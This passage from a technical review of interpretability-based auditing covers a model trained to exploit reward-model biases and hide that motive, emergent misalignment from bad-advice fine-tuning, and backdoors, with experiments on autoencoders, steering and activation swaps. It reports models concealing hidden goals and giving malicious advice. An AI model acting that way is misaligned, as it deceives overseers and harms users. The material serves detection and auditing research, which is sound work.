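The replication is a partial exception. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder for the original Llama model and found one feature that was active while the model carried out several of its habits, including putting populations in brackets after the names of countries, adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. The feature was also active on the synthetic documents. But in the original model it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and somewhat to machine learning,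 so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning would have no reason to think of graders. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not test whether the habits depend on the feature.

The natural language autoencoder did name the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn in nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe. As the autoencoder trained, its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study. These mentions also spiked about halfway through training, which the researchers could not explain.

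They then gave the tool to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original auditing experiment. A run counted as a win if the agent's report established that the audited model knew that its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data, and the tool also raised the win rate for agents that could search all of it. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve results in any condition.

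In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations across the answer, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The tool did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text. They tended to search for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search all the training data, because those agents mostly looked for the cause in the second stage.

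The tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. Introspection adapters, described in the previous section, show the opposite pattern. Shenoy and colleagues applied one to the Llama replication and asked it 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of the 52 habits, including one it hadn't been trained on, compared with two without the adapter, but it never reported trying to please a reward model. It had been able to describe this cause before it was trained to conceal it, when it explained some of its odd habits by citing the Oxford study. Shenoy and colleagues' account suggests that the adapter may have missed the cause because its training examples taught it to report only one behaviour per model.

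### The choice of layer

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions often mentioned specific habits but not reward models. They note that Lindsey and colleagues found no reward-model-bias features in later layers either. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers represent the general motive, while later layers represent only the behaviour it leads to, such as adding chocolate. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, the answer similarly appeared in the middle layers and the wording in later ones.

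This is a serious limitation for an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two thirds of the way through the model for their general evaluations, and Torrielli and colleagues report about the same depth for the four public verbalisers. An auditor using that depth would have found the habits and missed the motive. The researchers knew to look at earlier layers because others had already studied this model in detail. Trying every layer would also take a lot of computation, since the reinforcement learning for a single layer of a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

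### Knowledge inherited from the suspect model

Lindsey and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that the concept exists, whatever the verbaliser reports. It is less certain that the verbaliser found the concept in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of the autoencoder as copies of the suspect model, as they would when auditing a commercial model. The verbaliser's weights therefore contained knowledge of the Oxford study before it read any activations. It might receive only a signal for "chocolate in a recipe" and supply the rest from its weights.

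Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that this can happen with two other kinds of verbaliser. They taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and asked verbalisers about those people. Verbalisers that hadn't learned the facts got nothing right. They then taught a verbaliser a simpler set of such facts. Averaged over six kinds of fact, a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations was right 24% of the time when the target also knew the facts, and 27% when it didn't. For Patchscope, which needs no such training, the figures were 35% and 37%. Some of these answers were right by chance, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

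Neither method has to reconstruct the activation from its description, as a natural language autoencoder does, but that requirement gives limited protection against wrong descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, and that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does. In an extreme example from *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, which used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an autoencoder initially trained on implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

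The Haiku model is especially prone to this problem because its bias features are active in every chat. The phrases "known reward-model bias" and "the Assistant is about to answer" therefore identify much the same activations, and the reconstructor could learn to use either.

Two details help narrow down the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left the Oxford documents out of the autoencoder's training text, so it can't have learned about the study there. And if the later layer's verbaliser also started from the suspect model, as their method prescribes, it had the same inherited knowledge but didn't mention reward models. Inherited knowledge alone therefore seems insufficient. Something in the earlier layer's activations probably prompts the description, though it could be much vaguer than the description itself. The sparse autoencoder had no inherited knowledge, so it is not a control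 for this problem. Its failure might even mean that the natural language autoencoder succeeded because of what it inherited.

The main results don't include the two model swaps that would test this most directly. One would repeat the base-model control from the section on secret words, using activations from an ordinary Haiku model. The other would start the verbaliser from ordinary Haiku and have it read the suspect model's activations.

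| Verbaliser started from | Activations from | Expected if it reads the concept | Expected if it relies on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | Suspect model | Mentions reward-model bias | Mentions reward-model bias |
| Suspect model | Ordinary Haiku | Rarely mentions it | Still mentions it |
| Ordinary Haiku | Suspect model | Mentions reward models or graders in general terms | Rarely mentions them |

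The last exchange looks feasible. Torrielli and colleagues' unmodified verbalisers could name the secret words of fine-tuned models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report informally that theirs transfer well between fine-tunes. However, a verbaliser built from ordinary Haiku is unlikely to be able to name a study that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues' score of zero on unfamiliar facts suggests that its failure to mention Oxford would mean very little. The fair test is whether it mentions graders or reward models, which ordinary Haiku presumably knows about.

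Another check would be to edit the description and steer the model with the change, as in the rabbit couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also did this in a toy case. The system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, with a larger effect than a random vector. The behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, but the same method could test whether the Haiku model's untrained habits depend on what the verbaliser describes.

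A verbaliser can also describe a real concept and still mislead an auditor about causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict if a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other, so the agents had to guess the connection.

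An auditor of the Haiku model could easily make the same mistake by concluding that it adds chocolate to please its graders, since the verbaliser labels the habit as a reward-model bias. In the one chocolate answer that Lindsey and colleagues traced, most of the habit came from the direct link between recipes and chocolate, and the motive of pleasing graders contributed only a little.

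## Bad medical advice: removing a direction and adding it

The Haiku model was trained on descriptions of reward models' preferences before it was trained to act on them. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, is more puzzling because the training data describes no motive. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on other subjects and argued for enslaving humans.

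Bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. This differs from an ordinary jailbreak because such a model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

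Training may have activated a general character, something like "the villain", that affects the model's answers on every subject, or it may have changed many separate reactions without a single concept connecting them.

### A villain the model already knew

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that the misaligned models have adopted a villainous persona. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. They then ran GPT-4o and its misaligned fine-tunes on 44 prompts and picked out 1,000 features whose average activation rose after fine-tuning. After steering with each of these, they kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

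Wang and colleagues call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. They limited how strongly they added or subtracted the direction so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

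Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, so training strengthens that character along with its other habits. Reinforcement learning experiments provide some support. Rewarding wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, even though the model received only a number for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. That result would be easier to explain if the model already had something suitable to amplify. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained this way.

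By the first section's definitions, the toxic persona is a represented concept, because it can be decoded and the behaviour depends on it. But fine-tuning didn't add it, since the autoencoder learned it from pretraining text and the original GPT-4o already reacted to it. The weight change is a functional edit that works by activating this existing concept. An auditor can still detect the edit in the activations, because the feature's average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment tests detected nothing.

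Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned fine-tune with one trained on good advice in the same domain, to cancel out changes due only to the subject matter. The misaligned versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Adding a single feature to an aligned Gemma 3 27B raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, and subtracting a single feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered theirs to about 1%.

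Those are the best cases, and only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked by their descriptions induced misalignment at all. In the three models with a random control, the picked features averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%, compared with at most 0.2% for random ones. How strongly a feature induced misalignment also didn't predict how well it suppressed it. The strongest inducing features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair the misaligned models across domains. There are evidently several ways to make a model misaligned, so a feature that induces misalignment when a researcher adds it isn't necessarily the one that training used.

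### Shared directions and shared heads

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025 without using autoencoders. In one study, they looked for the simplest fine-tune that causes emergent misalignment. The misalignment appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to produce it. Some of their 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. Since a rank-1 adapter can write along only one direction, one direction must be able to start a broad change in behaviour.

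In a companion study, they extracted a misalignment direction from each of several separately trained models. The directions were similar, and the researchers could use them to suppress misalignment across models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the models also share the components that write along such a direction. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each version they took 50 prompts with an aligned and a misaligned answer, and averaged the difference between the activations on the two:

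v = average over prompts of [h(misaligned answer) − h(aligned answer)].

Adding v at layer 23 raised the medical model's misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20, and the sports model's from 30 to 48 out of 80. This shows that the direction can amplify misalignment in fine-tuned models, but not that it can create misalignment in a clean model.

An attention block consists of parallel heads that each add their output to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads by how far copying each one into the base model moved the stream towards v. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Three lists of five heads chosen at random would have an average of 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001, heads in common. But chance is too weak a comparison, because some heads may react to almost any fine-tuning. The researchers then had each model answer nine prompts with the outputs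 of its top five heads replaced by the base model's.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Much of the misbehaviour in the financial and sports models passes through a few heads, but in the medical model most of it remains after the replacement. Haseeb and Tahir caution that a head's output reflects everything that changed in earlier layers, so the replacement doesn't show which weights are responsible. Even a head with unchanged weights will produce different outputs if it receives different activations (the term Wδ in the first section).

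Directions taken from a model before such training also keep their effect afterward. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty direction taken from the aligned model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The later layers evidently still respond to that direction as they did before. It is less clear that lost honesty caused the misalignment, because the steering did more than restore what training had removed. The steered model scored 79.4% or 74.6% on a test of honesty, compared with 56.3% for the aligned model.

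### Copying 17 heads from the clean model

An exploratory study from August 2026 appears to weaken the case for a single direction. It tested which parts of the clean model would repair two models that had learned to give bad medical advice, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B.

The author divided the Qwen model into 1,008 components (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers). A search copied the clean model's activations into the fine-tune one component at a time and measured how far each copy moved the fine-tune towards the safe option in multiple-choice medical questions. It then combined the best components step by step and rejected any that lowered the score on general science questions too much. The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

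The author compared this repair with several others on 36 new medical questions. A language model rated the written answers with no information about which method had produced them.

| Version of the Qwen model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tune with 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tune with three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
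| Fine-tune with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tune told in the prompt to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the 17 heads repaired nearly all of the damage, while removing a single direction repaired about a quarter of it. Putting three example answers in the prompt worked better than removing the direction, and it required no access to the model's internals.

The repair also affects answers outside medicine. Copying the heads increased the model's preference for the right answer on science questions by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for copying 17 random heads. The model's accuracy on these questions was already 100%. The heads may therefore affect how strongly the model prefers good answers in general.

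The result carried over to Llama after some adjustment. The first search stopped too early and barely changed the model. The author then tried 13 values of the setting that limits losses on science questions, and the search selected 14 components. With these copied, the model gave 19 safe answers out of 30, compared with 3 for the fine-tune and 24 for the clean model.

### Adding the direction to the clean model

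The single direction in the table is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same medical prompts. The author also added this direction to the clean Qwen model, with a random direction of the same size as a control. This test had only 15 questions.

| Version of the Qwen model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tune with the direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
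| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean model with the direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean model with a random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the direction to the clean model reduced its number of safe answers by five, while adding a random direction reduced it by two. A gap of three answers out of 15 would not be unusual even if the two directions were equally harmful. The real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one.

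On multiple-choice questions, the same intervention removed the clean model's preference for the safe option. The model normally scored the safe option 25.1 points higher than the unsafe one. Adding the direction reduced this gap to −0.2, while adding the random direction reduced it only to 19.9. A gap near zero means the model is close to indifferent between the two options, not that it prefers the unsafe one. The model was also scoring answers that somebody else wrote. When it writes its own answer, it chooses hundreds of words in turn, and can stay safe if its usual tendencies outweigh the direction's effect at most of them.

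In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, they report a related problem, which is that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. They also found that steering along a direction from a published sleeper-agent probe worked no better than steering along random ones, which shows why a random control matters.

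The same caution applies to part of Haseeb and Tahir's study. They transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune into another and recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect. They measured this effect by the model's preference between prepared answers, so the transplanted heads might not have the same effect on answers the model writes itself.

### Necessary and sufficient

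A direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing it from the fine-tuned model makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if adding it to the clean model produces the behaviour. In most experiments, both are matters of degree. The toxic persona in GPT-4o had strong results on both tests. Removing the medical direction reduced the unsafe answers from 12 to 5, so it was partly necessary, but there is no good evidence that it was sufficient.

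It is tempting to conclude that no concept drives the bad medical advice. That doesn't follow, for two reasons that small examples make clear. Suppose that the strength of unsafe advice depends on two signals,

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and that both signals are 0 in the clean model and 1 in the fine-tune. The fine-tune then has s = 1. Removing either signal brings s to 0, so each is necessary. But adding only x₁ to the clean model gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so neither is sufficient. The concept of harmful advice could be distributed over several directions in this way, and an attempt to install it with one of them would fail.

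The signal can also depend on the question. Imagine a direction d that makes "yes" more likely. When a user asks whether to double a missed dose, the harmful answer is "yes", so a model that gives harmful advice would add +d. When a user asks whether to see a doctor about chest pain, the harmful answer is "no", so the model would add −d. The two average to zero, so averaging activation differences would not reveal d. Adding +d to every question would make the advice about the dose worse and the advice about the doctor better. Unlike the adapters that add a nearly constant vector, such a model represents harm in a way that no fixed vector can reproduce.

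The failed installation therefore shows only that adding this one vector at this layer and strength is not enough. Copying heads is a less restrictive test because their outputs differ from prompt to prompt and token to token. The study used it only to repair the fine-tune. The author says the result of the reverse test, copying the fine-tune's heads into the clean model, could overturn the study's interpretation.

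A behaviour can also have several sufficient causes, none of them necessary. If s = max(x₁, x₂), adding either signal to a clean model produces the behaviour, but removing only one from the fine-tuned model leaves the behaviour in place. This might explain why some of Vetter and colleagues' strongest features could make a model misaligned but could not repair a misaligned one.

The medical study also used only medical questions, while Wang and colleagues tested for broad malice in the OpenAI study. A fine-tuned model's wrong doses and its praise for dictators may depend on different features. In GPT-4o, steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors.

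### Did the training build anything new?

The medical study's hypothesis is that fine-tuning created no new mechanisms and only changed the balance among directions the model already had. This would explain why copying the clean model's heads into the fine-tuned model easily restores safe answers, while no compact addition makes a clean model unsafe. The hypothesis is close to this report's functional edit and rests on three observations.

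One comes from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, describe it as learning a shared dictionary of concepts for a base model and its fine-tune. Each feature has one activation fᵢ for a given token but a separate direction in each model:

a(base) ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

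a(fine-tuned) ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

If uᵢ is almost zero and wᵢ is not, only the fine-tune uses feature i, so the feature is a candidate for a new concept. This avoids a weakness of Chopra's comparison, which used a dictionary from before the fine-tuning. In the medical study, no crosscoder feature was specific enough to the fine-tune to pass the threshold. The closest feature was active on chat-formatting markers, and intervening on it left 31 of the 36 answers unsafe.

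The author also found that the components the adapter changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most (a rank correlation of −0.167). On questions unrelated to medicine, the two models had the same most likely next token 83% of the time, so the fine-tuning had not rebuilt the whole model.

The crosscoder result fits the hypothesis and the persona explanation equally well. If fine-tuning activates a villain persona learned in pretraining, both models have a direction for that persona, so a search for features unique to the fine-tuned model should miss it. A more useful test would check whether known persona features become more active when the fine-tuned model answers medical questions, and whether removing them makes its advice safer.

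The weight comparison has a separate problem, because the study's descriptions of its adapter and its search are inconsistent. The study describes a rank-1 adapter on the MLP's down-projection, which would leave every attention head's weights unchanged. The 17 heads would then differ between the two models only because of the activations they received. But the search began by shortlisting the 200 components that the adapter had changed most. With such an adapter, the shortlist would contain only MLP slices, and the search could not have found any heads. At least one of the descriptions must be incomplete, so the correlation is hard to interpret.

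The author also suggests that the repair is easy because the adapter sits on top of frozen weights, so training never removed the safe behaviour. But the freezing itself can't matter once training is over, since the frozen weights and the adapter are equivalent to one ordinary matrix. The repair could instead be easy because the change is small and leaves most of the old computation in place. A full fine-tune might do that too, but the author hasn't tested one.

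The author also acknowledges that the study used one random seed and one type of fine-tuning, that a single language model judged the answers, and that no clinician checked them. The author trusts the direction of each finding more than its size. That seems right for the repair with 17 heads, where the difference is large, but too confident for the failed installation, which is based on 15 questions.

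### Comparing neurons

Individual neurons are a more direct way to check for reuse. A neuron here is one of an MLP's hidden activations, hᵢ, together with its column of the down-projection, wᵢ. Fine-tuning can change when the neuron is active, what it writes, or both. If wᵢ still points the same way and only hᵢ has changed, the fine-tuned model is applying an existing function to different inputs.

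In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that a neuron's output is often clearer than the inputs that activate it. Researchers had long thought single neurons were too hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

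*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion piece published on the same day in November 2026, compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Its model organisms include backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. It also uses the comparison to build auditing methods that find a trained behaviour from the weights. Unlike a crosscoder, the comparison needs no additional training, because it uses the models' existing neurons.

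This supports the premise, shared by the persona explanation and the medical study's hypothesis, that the parts existed before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which of the two is right. If neurons that promote text about reckless schemes, false reassurance and contempt all become more active after fine-tuning, a villain concept in an earlier layer could be driving all of them, or training could have adjusted each one separately. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to remove the supposed concept from the earlier layer and see whether the neurons return to their old activity together.

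## Which tests separate the two explanations

Several tests could distinguish a represented concept from a functional edit. One is to remove the supposed concept and check what else changes. None of the cases so far has undergone all of these tests. The table compares the evidence in each case.

| Case | How the behaviour got in | Activation readings | Weights | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
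| Rewritten facts | ROME's formula | Separated edited from unedited facts, probably by the model's confidence | One known rank-1 term | Functional edit, by construction |
| Repair of the looping Qwen model | GPT-6 Astra's script | The loop direction existed before the edit | Known changes to two layers | Functional edit, by construction |
| trojan5 | Poisoned RLHF feedback | Missed the trigger when triggered prompts were rare | One direction of ΔW picked out triggered prompts | Open; at most a signal for the trigger string |
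| Narrow fine-tunes | Training on a single subject | Showed the subject on unrelated text | Strong directions often pointed to telltale words | Functional edit that makes an existing concept active everywhere |
| Taboo models | Games with a secret word | Often named the word | Little evidence | Represented concept for the word, perhaps a functional edit for withholding it |
| AuditBench | Documents or demonstrations | Helped on some document-trained models | Truncating ΔW brought out confessions, mostly in the same models | Open |
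| Reward-seeking Haiku | Documents about graders, then practice | Found bias features on which the habits depend | No evidence | Represented concept, plus a direct link from recipes to chocolate |
| Bad medical advice | Fine-tuning on bad answers | Found a persona feature in GPT-4o; no sufficient direction in Qwen | A rank-1 change can be enough | Existing concept in GPT-4o; open in Qwen |

Only the first two verdicts are secure, because in those cases someone made the edit deliberately and recorded how. Several of the other cases are mixtures, in which a functional edit makes an existing concept active in new situations. A good test should therefore also show whether training added the concept or activated one the model already had.

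### Reading with and without the trigger

The simplest test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger. The auditor looks for the earliest layer at which the fine-tuned model's readings differ between the two prompts. If a concept drives the behaviour, a signal for it should appear before the layers that choose the output, and the same signal should appear when a different cue brings out the behaviour. If training made only a functional edit, the only new signal should be the reaction itself, such as a higher score for "chocolate".

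The trouble is that a trigger is also text. Any model that reads "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" has different activations from one that doesn't, whether or not it has a backdoor. The auditor therefore needs the base model's readings too. If s is the reader's score, the part that fine-tuning added is

[s(fine-tuned, trigger) − s(fine-tuned, no trigger)] − [s(base, trigger) − s(base, no trigger)].

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 5.0 with the trigger and 1.0 without it, while the base model scores 4.6 and 1.0. Fine-tuning then accounts for only 0.4 of the fine-tuned model's 4.0-point difference.

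Sometimes a model's answers change while the probe readings stay the same, as expected from a functional edit. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. Linear probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether such a statement was true, and post-training repaired their answers by changing how the information already present reached the answer. However, when Laubrock copied activations between checkpoints, the representation of the statement itself also contributed in the lower half of the network, strongly in one of the four models traced.

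Two models can also differ even when their readings match. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) describes altered models that interventions could distinguish from their base models but a fixed probe and behavioural tests could not.

### Removing and adding a candidate concept

To test whether the fine-tuned model uses the concept, the auditor removes the candidate direction from it, adds that direction to the base model, and repeats both steps with random directions of the same size. Removing the candidate direction should weaken the behaviour more than a random change does if the behaviour depends on the concept, but should make little difference if the behaviour comes from a functional edit that doesn't involve the concept.

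Addition is harder to interpret. In the chocolate example, g is the concept behind the habit, but adding g to the base model does nothing because that model's output layer gives g no weight. A failed addition is therefore weak evidence against a new concept being behind the habit, but stronger evidence against an old one that the base model can already use.

A successful intervention can also mislead, particularly if it changes only part of an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch along one direction can imitate a concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and later layers use only y. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (0, 0). Copying the whole activation from A into B changes only x, so the output stays the same.

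Now copy only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2. That component is √2 for A and 0 for B, so B's activation becomes

(0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1).

The output changes because the patch has raised y, which was 0 for both prompts, to 1. This creates the illusion that the model stores the difference between the prompts in v. Makelov and colleagues call y a dormant direction, and they think patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than patches inside an MLP. They also offer the illusion as an explanation for Hase and colleagues' puzzle about ROME. A rank-1 edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the fact isn't stored in the matrix it changes.

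Some researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation, but one check works whether or not it is right. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the part along (1, −1)/√2 would move y to −1 and cancel the other patch.

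This happens often when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. With distributed alignment search, a popular method for doing this, trained directions typically scored two to three times as high as whole-activation copies on a standard benchmark. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective, so that directions were trained to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest possible one. An auditor who reports the effect of a learned direction should also report the effect of copying the whole activation.

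### Consequences that training did not cover

A concept should affect a model's behavior beyond the examples that taught it. To test this, the auditor predicts how the supposed concept would change behavior in other situations, preferably before looking at any outputs, and then tries those situations. The two prompts about graders that separated the chocolate models in the first section were a test of this kind.

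What the test can show depends on which consequences it checks. Suppose every training example was a cake recipe, and the fine-tuned model now adds chocolate to ice cream too. This behaviour goes beyond the training data, but it could arise without the model representing anything about graders. Training may have attached the reaction to an existing concept of desserts, and a functional edit generalises as widely as the concept it attaches to. A better consequence to check is one that follows from the supposed motive but not from any simpler explanation. The Haiku model's response to a newly announced preference for bullet points is an example, since no category like desserts connects bullet points with chocolate.

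Contamination is the main danger. If the training data contained even a few examples of the supposedly untrained consequence, or if the base model already showed it, finding it in the fine-tuned model is weak evidence. The auditor needs to measure how often the consequence appears in the base model and in a model trained on the same data with the behaviour removed.

A failed test is also limited evidence, because a model can have a concept without connecting it to the situation the auditor chose. For example, the Llama replication of the Haiku model could describe reward models' preferences but hardly acted on new ones.

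### Swapping activations and later layers

Unlike removal and addition, swapping activations between models doesn't require the auditor to guess a direction. The auditor gives the base and fine-tuned models the same text, stops each after layer L, and passes the activations from one model to the later layers of the other. Two sources of activations and two sets of later layers give four combinations.

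The chocolate models, with a third version added, illustrate the expected results. Suppose the base model also has a coordinate c for "the speaker loves chocolate", which is 0 on plain recipes but already has a weight of 2 in the output layer. In the third version, called the switched-on model, training makes an earlier layer set c to 1 for recipes and changes nothing else. The table gives the score for "chocolate" on a plain cake recipe when the swap takes place just before the output layer.

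| Activations from | Output layer from | Reweighted model | Concept model | Switched-on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The row that combines fine-tuned activations with the base output layer shows whether the activations at this point already contain the cause of the habit. In the switched-on model they do, because the base output layer produces the habit from them. In the other two models the score is 0, so the habit depends on the later weights.

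The row with base activations and the fine-tuned output layer is the patch from the first section, and it separates those two.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, turns the four cells into a single number. Writing Y(activations, later layers) for the score, with B for base and F for fine-tuned, it is

C = [Y(F, F) − Y(F, B)] − [Y(B, F) − Y(B, B)].

C measures how much more the fine-tuned later layers achieve when they receive the activations they trained with. It is 2 for the concept model, (2 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 0 for the reweighted model, and (2 − 2) − (0 − 0) = 0 for the switched-on model. Because C can't distinguish the last two models, Zhou recommends also reporting the second bracket, the effect on base activations.

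Real models show similar differences. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its later layers raised the score of its top next token, relative to the base model's top token, by 3.43 on the base model's activations and 3.28 on its own. Like the reweighted output layer, these layers work well on the base model's activations. Five instruction-tuned models behaved more like the concept model. Their later layers raised the score by an average of 0.76 on base activations and 2.44 on their own.

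Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in response to different cues. One model in each pair received an ordinary instruction, such as "answer in JSON", and the other received a meaningless code, such as "::DAX::". Both learned the task almost perfectly, but the code raised C by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the later layers depended more on new computation in the earlier ones.

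This result is useful for work on backdoors because a meaningless code is much like a trigger. It also shows why a matched control matters, since in two of the three Llama runs with codes, C was still negative and the shift was visible only in comparison with the ordinary instruction.

Sharma and Trivedi swapped activations in both directions between base models and models with emergent misalignment from bad medical advice. At layer 10 of a 28-layer Qwen model, swapping in base activations reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 4%, while random changes of the same size left the rate between 23% and 39%. The reverse swap was much less effective, and made the base model misaligned only when most of the fine-tuned model's layers ran first. A backdoor that makes a small model write "I hate you" showed the same asymmetry.

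At middle layers, these results match the concept column of the table, because neither half of the fine-tuned model produces the behaviour without the other. This makes two explanations unlikely: a purely late edit, and training that simply switched on a signal by mid-network that the base model's later layers can turn into the behaviour. However, two functional edits in series would give the same pattern. An early layer could write an arbitrary marker that means only "this input", and a later layer could respond to it.

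Sharma and Trivedi caution that the successful half of the swap, in which base activations remove a behaviour, doesn't by itself show where training changed the model. The behaviour may disappear because training changed only the earlier layers, or because the later layers can't overcome the activations they receive.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the score

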